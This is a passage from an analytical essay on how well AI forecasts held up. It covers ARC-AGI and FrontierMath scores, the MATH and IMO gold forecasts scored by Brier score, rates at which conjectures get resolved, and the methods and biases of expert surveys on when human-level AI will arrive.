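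The fair comparison between the two models is therefore 7.8% to 62.7%. News reports often gave it as 7.8% to 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did too. The article adds that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. Much of Astra's shortfall in the Standard harness seems to come from a poor memory for its own work. This supports both the sceptics who say memory is a weakness of LLMs and their opponents, who expected engineers to supply it from outside the network. Neither score measures whether a system can keep learning for months.

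Astra's approach to the games looks rather like what Chollet had forecast. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for objects, positions and plans. When it could also run code, it wrote maze solvers and search programs for particular games. A much smaller language model, which won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for open-source entries, also treats each game as a programming problem. But Chollet had expected researchers to build the program search, whereas Astra's developers trained a general model that wrote programs when useful.

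In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize was also wrong about this, having thought before the launch that machines might eventually solve the games but would need far more moves than people because they would have to explore more.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. It took the same position before any model did well. By Chollet's criterion, AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Under that criterion, how quickly AI solves each new version of the benchmark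 matters more than any single score.

### Are reasoning models still language models?

The models that did well on ARC-AGI start as ordinary LLMs trained to predict text. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version, the model attempts a problem several times, and the training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and the others less likely, without a person having to show the model how to reason.

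Such training can greatly improve a model's performance without changing the network's design. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Whether the sceptics were wrong about LLMs depends on whether models such as o3 count as LLMs. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, described o3's predecessor, o1, as "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI had not published o3's method, but Chollet guessed that the model was doing something new, searching through possible chains of reasoning as if they were programs, which would make it an example of the approach he had recommended. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic AI, claimed in 2025 that models which write and run code had vindicated him.

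All of them are partly right. The network and much of its training come from deep learning. The reward-based training comes from Sutton's field, and the code that the models write and run is as symbolic as Simon and Newell's programs. Chollet's 2024 forecast was right if the tradition means neural networks that learn only to predict text. In that case, those who thought larger models alone would be enough were wrong, as GPT-4.5's score suggests. But the forecast was wrong within six months if the tradition means large neural networks trained with as much computing power as possible.

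The second description is more useful to a funder. OpenAI did not have to abandon its models, staff or computers to build o3. Chollet predicted the form of the solution better than the research tradition it would come from. A company that had taken his advice to make systems test many possible solutions would have been working on the right problem, but one that had avoided LLMs on his advice would have had nothing to train.

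This ambiguity affects LeCun's position less. He objects to systems that reason by generating tokens, which includes reasoning models, and he has long treated reinforcement learning as a minor ingredient. But his forecast is about human-level intelligence, and ARC-AGI results cannot settle it. The AAAI respondents' views are harder to judge, because some may have meant only larger LLMs and others all of deep learning. If a system like Astra develops into AGI through several more additions of this size, both the 76% and their opponents will be able to say they were right.

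## Mathematics problems

Forecasts about mathematics are less open to this kind of argument because experts can usually agree on whether an answer or a proof is correct. Since 2021, several groups have recorded probabilities for what AI systems would solve and by when. The goal was clear at the time, but nobody knew which method would reach it.

### The MATH contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had released. The problems are not multiple choice, and the best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) thinks experts would score about 90% and most people below 50%. One person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

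Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score on each benchmark on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. Their central forecast for MATH in 2022 was 12.7%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of them thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The forecasters expected a score of just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt considered optimistic.

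On the day the 2022 forecasts came due, Google's language model Minerva scored 50.3%, well above the forecast of 12.7%. The forecasters had expected this much progress to take almost four years, but it took ten months. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been too high.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, but this was not the main reason the forecasts were too low. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, called his own prediction "quite poor" and thought the 2022 result of 50.3% would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 score using different software, and the 2022 result was already around the group's 75th percentile for 2026. However, the Hypermind forecasters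 overestimated progress on a test of recognising images altered to fool the system.

A reader who commented on the results pointed out that by mid-2021 researchers had tried very few models on MATH, and had not yet had them work through problems step by step. A low score after so little effort is weak evidence that a benchmark is hard. The reader suggested looking at how scores on earlier benchmarks had changed soon after publication. On one language test, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

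Minerva was an ordinary large language model that Google had trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It wrote out many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) notes that choosing the answer this way added almost 17 percentage points to Minerva's score, because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right. Even without this step, Minerva would have scored about 33%.

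Forecasts improved once this method existed. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distribution for June 2023, based partly on a list of changes that might add points, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning. The result was 69.6%, close to the middle of his distribution, and the community forecast on Metaculus did about as well. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that new models would also train on more data. This was a forecast one year ahead, about improvements to a known method. By early 2025 a DeepSeek model had scored 97.3% on a sample of 500 MATH problems, far above the 2021 contest's forecast for that year.

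### Gold at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students have two four-and-a-half-hour sessions to prove six results, each worth seven points. In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, were debating how suddenly AI would advance and looked for a question on which their probabilities would differ. They chose whether an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at it under the contest's time limits. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%, which he later treated as exactly 16%.

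Later in 2022, a forecasting tournament asked domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) when an AI would win gold. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts gave it 8.6%.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had the same two sessions as the students, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former Olympiad medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI. Two days later Google DeepMind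 announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model. The Olympiad's coordinators had graded Gemini's proofs, so that result did not depend on graders the company had picked.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 |

All of them did worse than someone who had said 50%, who would have scored 0.250. A single question is little evidence about anyone's skill, though. Brier scores also barely differ between small probabilities. A forecaster who had said 0.1% would have scored 0.998, only slightly worse than the superforecasters, despite thinking gold 23 times less likely.

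Christiano proposed comparing the probabilities by their ratio instead. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned one "bit" of credit, enough to double his weight relative to Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. The superforecasters did much worse than either man by this measure, because they gave gold a seventh of Yudkowsky's probability. Domain experts also did better than superforecasters on MATH, giving a 21.4% probability to the score that systems eventually reached, against the superforecasters' 9.3%. Many superforecasters seem to have missed the news about Minerva. In the tournament's first round, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, when the record was already 50% or about to be.

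The best early forecast came from a play-money market that a reader set up for Christiano's question. It stood at 58% until a trader who expected an easy profit bet it down to 40%. Even 40% would have scored 0.360.

### What counted as a win

Christiano and Yudkowsky took their conditions from an existing competition for AI, the IMO Grand Challenge. Its full rules also required a program that anyone could inspect and proofs that software could check, and the systems of July 2025 met neither requirement. Yudkowsky had objected in advance to requiring an inspectable program, because the rule could exclude a system with the necessary ability. Christiano accepted that he had lost. However, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) did require an open-source system, so OpenAI's and Google's results could not settle it. Its median forecast in early 2025 was April 2026, but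 this was for a different event from the one Christiano and Yudkowsky had forecast.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve an Olympiad's hardest problem by 2025. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, counting and arranging things). In that case he chose problem 3, because he expected algebra to be easier for machines. Both were true in 2024. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five students had solved, but failed on problem 3. Even a solution to problem 3 would not have counted, because AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems. In 2025 the hardest problem was problem 6, and neither gold-level system solved it.

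Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem therefore scored 0.002. He correctly expected that an AI would not solve it. He also understood that gold was more likely, because in some years a student can win it without solving the hardest problem. But he underestimated the probability that an AI would solve the other five.

### Formal proof or ordinary language

A program can produce a mathematical proof in two main ways. It can write a formal proof in a language such as Lean, which software checks line by line. The program can then try huge numbers of steps, verify with certainty when it has succeeded, and learn from its successes. But someone first has to translate the problem into Lean. Or it can reason in ordinary language, which is how most mathematics is written, but then no simple program can check the proof.

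Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky put a probability on either form. Christiano thought they were hopeful about similar methods, and he wrote his post in response to OpenAI's work on formal proofs. The technical discussion under the post was mostly about specialised solvers. One commenter, who had been on the jury of a comparable competition, thought existing algebra programs could probably solve most Olympiad geometry problems, which would be worth 14 points in some years. The rules of the Grand Challenge had included an implicit forecast about form, because they required formal proofs.

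In July 2024, formal proof seemed to be ahead of reasoning in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* announced a score of 28, one point below gold. Most of the points came from AlphaProof, which used Lean after people had translated the problems for it. The announcement also mentioned a separate system that needed no translation and whose results "showed great promise". A year later, the gold-level systems from OpenAI and Google both worked in ordinary language. Later that month, the company Harmonic announced Lean proofs of the same five problems those systems had solved. A forecaster who expected formal proof search to reach gold level by 2025 would have been right, unless they also thought it was the only way to get there.

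The date was also hard to foresee because it depended partly on decisions that no forecaster in 2022 could have known about. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* recounts that a team of three at OpenAI began its Olympiad project only a few months before the contest, as a long shot. Christiano had noted that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that companies had invested little in proving theorems, so a few determined teams could change the rate of progress.

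After the result, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argued that a trend had existed after all. OpenAI's o3 model could complete software tasks that take people 20 minutes, with an 80% success rate. The post added nine months of progress, with task length doubling every three months, and got 160 minutes, which is more than the 90 minutes students have per problem. Doubling every four months would give 95 minutes, but doubling every seven months, the longer-run average, would give only 49. The post used the fastest of these rates, chosen after the result was known, so its calculation shows that gold was plausible but not that anyone could have been confident of it.

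### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains problems much harder than those in the Olympiad. A program can check the answers to most of them. Leading mathematicians described the problems as their best guesses at what would stump AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024.

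In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best system solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that had remained unsolved by any AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems could no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

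The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Before then, some systems' correct answers may have been marked wrong. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a system that scored 5% would have solved about 9% of the rest, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

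Research contributions are harder to forecast than results on problems with an answer key. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the middle of the year AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, and the author decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians set questions from their own unpublished research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved over half of them, but with varying amounts of human help.

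### Problems that nobody has solved

Somebody already knows the answer to each problem in FrontierMath and First Proof. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions that nobody has answered, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) of the 68 that Epoch gave it in a run with a fixed budget.

The contrast with 97.6% is partly due to selection. People and earlier AI systems had already solved many of the easier Erdős problems, and some of the rest may need mathematics that does not yet exist. A system that can answer nearly every question specialists have answered may still solve few of those they have tried and failed to solve. But two new solutions from one run is a lot by the standards of human research, even though some Erdős problems have had little attention.

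Counts of the Erdős problems that AI has "solved" can overstate its contribution. Scientific American found that most of the early help was a kind of literature search, in which a model located or combined existing theorems. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input. People were also working harder on the problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes strangers meeting on Bloom's site to discuss them, and many of these people had become active in autumn 2025. A faster rate of solutions since then is therefore not all due to AI.

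On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the formal premises, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and interesting. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs may contain errors. As of 7 October, outside mathematicians have had one day to read the manuscripts, so nobody knows how many contain correct and new theorems.

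Long before this, the mathematician Timothy Gowers roughly forecast how and when computers would change mathematics. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that he expected a short golden age in which computers would do the more boring parts of research. He thought that over the next century they would become good enough at proving theorems to transform the subject completely. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon think the golden age has begun. Gowers himself says that GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved, on the first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. The order of events he predicted seems right so far, but "during the next century" is too vague to have helped anyone plan.

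### How long conjectures stay open

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal's study for the research group AI Impacts, shows how long people took to resolve conjectures before AI could prove theorems. Bergal used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and noted when mathematicians proposed each one and when, if ever, they resolved it.

Leaving out unsolved conjectures, or treating them as solved on the day of the study, would make conjectures look easier than they are. Bergal instead used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that considers each age separately. If 50 conjectures stayed open for at least 80 years and mathematicians resolved one of them at that age, the fraction remaining open past that age is 49/50. Multiplying all such fractions up to a given age gives the share of conjectures still open then. An unsolved conjecture that is 70 years old counts only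 in the fractions up to 70 years.

The results fit a curve in which half of all conjectures remain open after 117 years:

P(still open after *t* years) = 2<sup>−*t*/117</sup>.

This corresponds to a constant hazard rate of 0.6% a year, so a conjecture of any age has a 6% chance of being resolved within ten years and a 26% chance within fifty.

Bergal warns that the sample is biased. People may remember an old conjecture because someone solved it, or because it was unusually hard, and these biases push the estimate in opposite directions. A constant rate for the whole group doesn't mean that every conjecture is equally likely to be solved. Mathematicians tend to solve the easier ones early, which should lower the rate as conjectures age, but the number of mathematicians has grown enormously, which should raise it. The two effects may roughly cancel out.

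Bergal suggests using the figure as a starting point for theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones. The figure applies better to a precise question about what some class of algorithms can do than to the problem of common sense, which has no agreed statement to prove.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003, and the other six were still open in 2025. Counting from 2000, the seven problems had been open for a combined total of about 155 years, which gives a rate of about 0.6% per problem per year. Because this rate is based on one solution, it could easily be several times too high or too low.

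At Bergal's rate, there would be a 41% chance that someone would solve at least one of the remaining six problems in the fifteen years to 2040, if success on each is independent of success on the others. This calculation does not account for AI.

In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who answer repeated surveys, gave probabilities for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter at most 30%. With six problems and a constant hazard rate *h* for each, the chance of at least one solution in fifteen years is

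1 − e<sup>−90*h*</sup>.

A probability of 81% therefore implies that AI solves each problem at a rate of about 1.8% a year, three times the historical rate for people. A probability of 30% implies 0.4% a year, about two-thirds of the historical rate. The rates implied by the two groups' nearest members differ by a factor of less than five, which is not much for a method that did not yet exist. If AI solves one of the problems by 2040, a forecast of 81% will have a Brier score of 0.036 and one of 30% will have a score of 0.490. If it does not, the scores will be 0.656 and 0.090.

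Forecasters gave too little probability to rapid progress on both MATH and the Olympiad, which is a reason to lean towards the higher figure. The Erdős run is a reason for caution, because mathematicians have tried much harder to solve the Millennium problems than most of the 68 problems in that run. The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra existed and before OpenAI's September 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of one of the six open Millennium problems. The unreleased model behind that claim also wrote the 722 manuscripts.

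A result about these equations need not solve the prize problem. Live Science notes that DeepMind had earlier found new solutions to equations of fluid dynamics but was still some way from answering the general question. The Clay Institute awards a prize only after a solution has been published for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. If a proof is found in 2039, a forecast that the problem will be solved by 2040 could therefore be right while a forecast that the prize will be won by then is wrong.

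## Surveys about human-level machine intelligence

People disagree about what would count as human-level AI and have no agreed way to measure how far off it is. Since at least 1972, some have therefore asked AI researchers when they expect it. These surveys are among the most quoted forecasts in the field, although rewording the question can change the results by decades.

### What researchers have answered since 1972

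In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked how long computers would take to show adult human-level intelligence, and gave them a few periods to choose from. Almost nobody chose less than twenty years. The rest divided fairly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty, so the median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Simon's forecast that machines would do all human work within twenty years was more optimistic than most answers in Michie's poll.

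Michie's survey is the only one discussed here whose median date has passed. If "adult human level" means matching people at nearly everything, respondents who chose twenty or fifty years were too optimistic, and only the roughly one-third who chose more than fifty years can still be right.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the theory of AI, people at two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. They received 170 replies to 549 invitations. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing was 2040, or 2050 among the 29 highly cited authors who replied. The people at the AGI conferences, who presumably thought AGI worth working on, supplied 72 of the 170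 replies.

AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys, led by Katja Grace, of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first, from 2016.

The first round had 352 respondents, about one in five of those invited. The second, in 2022, had 738. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the third, which had 2,778 respondents in autumn 2023. All four rounds use a stricter definition of HLMI than Müller and Bostrom did. Machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but they don't have to be in use.

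AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median date for HLMI was 2042.

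| Survey | Replies used | 50% chance of human-level AI | Years ahead | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | 2022 | 50 | not asked |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 | 27 | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

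The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months to autumn 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The same surveys asked about 32 narrower tasks, and the dates for those moved earlier by only one year on average, with eleven moving later. This suggests that most researchers do not forecast HLMI by estimating how long each step towards it will take.

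### Tasks and occupations

For the last column of the table, AI Impacts asked a different, randomly chosen group of respondents when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should be possible no later than HLMI. Yet respondents put it 77 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 69 years after in 2023 and 56 years after in 2024.

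Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. If the questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording. But the questions differ in several other ways, and each could explain some of the gap.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so some respondents may have allowed for a war or a collapse when they answered the question about full automation. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but only a 20% chance of full automation by 2051. For disruption to explain the whole gap, researchers would have to think a major disruption to science by the middle of the century more likely than not, with at most about a 40% chance (0.2/0.5) of avoiding it. Disruption can therefore hardly explain most of the gap.

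The order of the questions is a more likely cause of the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. Before answering about full automation, respondents said when they expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category of answers was computing and mathematics, which suggests that many respondents thought of work like their own. Someone who has just spent several minutes thinking about jobs that are hard to automate is likely to give a later date than someone who reads a one-sentence definition. If so, the order caused part of the gap, and the word "occupation" caused less of it than the headline figures suggest. A survey could test this by asking half of the respondents the same occupation questions before the HLMI question.

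Respondents may also have read the two questions differently. They may have associated "occupation" with physical work, which needs robots, and "task" with work done at a computer. They may also have estimated when firms would replace their workers, although they were instructed to consider only whether doing so was feasible.

If respondents took the occupation question to include robots and the task question to exclude them, both dates could be reasonable answers to different questions. But if the order of the questions moved the date by decades, neither date reflects a firm opinion.

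### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and had to say in how many years each would apply. The other half received numbers of years and had to give probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers from 2023 before any processing:

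| What respondents had to give | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 50% | 20 years | 70 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within the longest period offered | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

Researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years when they were asked for a year, but within 40 years when they were asked for probabilities. They were randomly assigned one version of the question, and both versions defined HLMI the same way, so the form of the question must have caused the difference. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

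Other answers in the 2023 survey are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. The blogger TheZvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objected that a machine that does everything better than people is already vastly better. This overstates the point a little, since a machine that is only slightly better and slightly cheaper would meet the definition of HLMI. But 10% still seems low after two more years of progress, if respondents had the definition in mind.

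### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers to estimate that person's probability of HLMI by each year. It then averages the curves and uses the year in which the average reaches 50% as the headline date. This average is very sensitive to a minority with extreme views. If three researchers give HLMI by 2040 a chance of 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% but the median is 10%.

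Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers, using the median and pooling the questions about tasks and occupations. He obtained a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same answers can therefore support headline dates of 2047, 2073 or 2116. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and moderate confidence in pooling the two questions. He is much surer that summaries should show how far the respondents disagree. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

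The answers about full automation by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so a single date from the middle of them describes almost nobody's opinion.

People who cite the survey usually leave all this out. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic works that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for human-level performance. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. His pooled figure would stop authors from choosing the date they prefer, but it is not necessarily a better forecast, because it averages two contradictory answers and the truth may lie near one of them or near neither.

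### Who takes part

Critics of the surveys often point to their response rates, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that this is normal for a survey sent to so many people. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the team paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

The team also compared respondents with people who had not replied. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to take part, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date, but the change would be far smaller than the gap between the two questions.

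Staff at the leading AI companies are a more serious omission. Portfolio reports that they are probably underrepresented in the fourth survey, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts recruits respondents. These staff know the most about the newest systems, though they also have a financial interest in the technology. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Respondents gave them the month OpenAI announced o3, and before any system had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

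### The spreadsheet error

A representative sample of experts is useful only if experts know something about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper seemed to show that they don't. It attributed 62 of its 95 predictions to experts and 33 to non-experts, and the two sets of dates looked similar. They also resembled the dates in older predictions that had already failed. Many readers concluded that AI researchers' predictions were no more informative than anyone else's.

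The column that Grace found they had misread was one of eight that recorded how each person had arrived at a date, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument. It was headed "expert authority" and had exactly 62 entries. It seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and other people who relied on experts. Under the misreading, an AI researcher who had given an argument would have counted as a non-expert, and someone who had made several predictions could have counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

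The correction removes the evidence that experts and laypeople make similar forecasts, but it does not show that experts forecast better. In Armstrong's recount, AI researchers' predicted dates differed from futurists', but this difference does not show which group is right. The finding that predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead still holds because it did not depend on the faulty column. The resemblance to older, failed predictions also still holds.

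Sarma and colleagues call the clustering "moving horizon" bias, a tendency to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever one is asked, and they warn that the dataset behind it is limited. The surveys don't fit this pattern, with medians of 50, 27, 45, 38, 24 and 18 years ahead. Since 2016, the predicted wait has shrunk by much more than the time that has passed. One likely reason is that Armstrong and Sotala's data came from people who had chosen to publish a prediction. Someone who expects AI in 20 years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 150, but surveys include both.

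### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Sarma and colleagues regard experts' lack of a track record on AGI as the most important weakness of such surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, partly addresses this by asking the same people about many nearer-term events. Some questions come due within a year or two, so the institute can score the answers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month and compares their forecasts with the general public's. It began in 2025 with 339 experts. A separate group of superforecasters answers the same questions, and participants explain their reasoning.

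The experts greatly underestimated the speed of progress on at least one of these. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, though later scores could be lower because the benchmark's problems change regularly. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. According to Portfolio, the public expected even less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts.

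Another LEAP result shows how easily a report can misstate a survey's answers. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms any software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks. But LEAP had asked participants what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched that scenario. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will say so should answer 23%, even though they see no chance that a majority will. The institute corrected the report after a reader pointed this out.

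Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey about benchmarks and other developments in 2025, in which people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when high scores will lead to machines that can do every job, so accurate forecasts of scores do not show whose date for HLMI is right. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding from LiveCodeBench Pro that experts' dates for HLMI are also too late.

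### Metaculus and a poll from October 2026

On Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any time, and each question lists the conditions a system must meet. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics part of an American university entrance exam and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The requirements for the "first general AI system" include passing a harder conversation test and assembling a model car.

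The forecast date for the weaker system could move later even while AI systems improve. Programs passed 90% on Winograd schemas in 2019, and language models have become very good at school mathematics, but the question resolves only if somebody shows that one system meets all the conditions, including the game. If no company has a reason to do this, the forecast can move later without any change in what people think AI can do. The Metaculus community's 2023 forecast for the stronger system was 2033, fourteen years earlier than the date AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI that year. The two groups did not necessarily disagree, since a system could meet the Metaculus conditions without being able to do every task.

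Respondents to an October 2026 poll gave much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Some 22% said that AGI already existed, another 44% expected it within five years, and 52% said that it would take a fundamental discovery. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% must have said both that AGI already existed or would within five years, and that it would take a fundamental discovery. These respondents either expect the discovery very soon or did not connect the two questions.

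A poll of 103 people by the news site Cybernews is weak evidence of what the field thinks. The poll's definition of AGI probably matters as much as its sample, because "a wide range" of tasks is a much lower standard than AI Impacts' "every task". Someone could tell Cybernews that AGI exists and tell AI Impacts that HLMI will arrive in 2042 without contradicting themselves.

### Do the errors average out?

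Grace and her colleagues accept that their respondents are not skilled forecasters, but point out that the average of many poor guesses can still be quite accurate. At an English livestock fair in 1906, for example, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and the middle guess was within 1% of the true weight. Some guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out.

How well this works depends on how far people make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of *n* forecasters has a typical error of *σ* years, and that *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The typical error of their average is then

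*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

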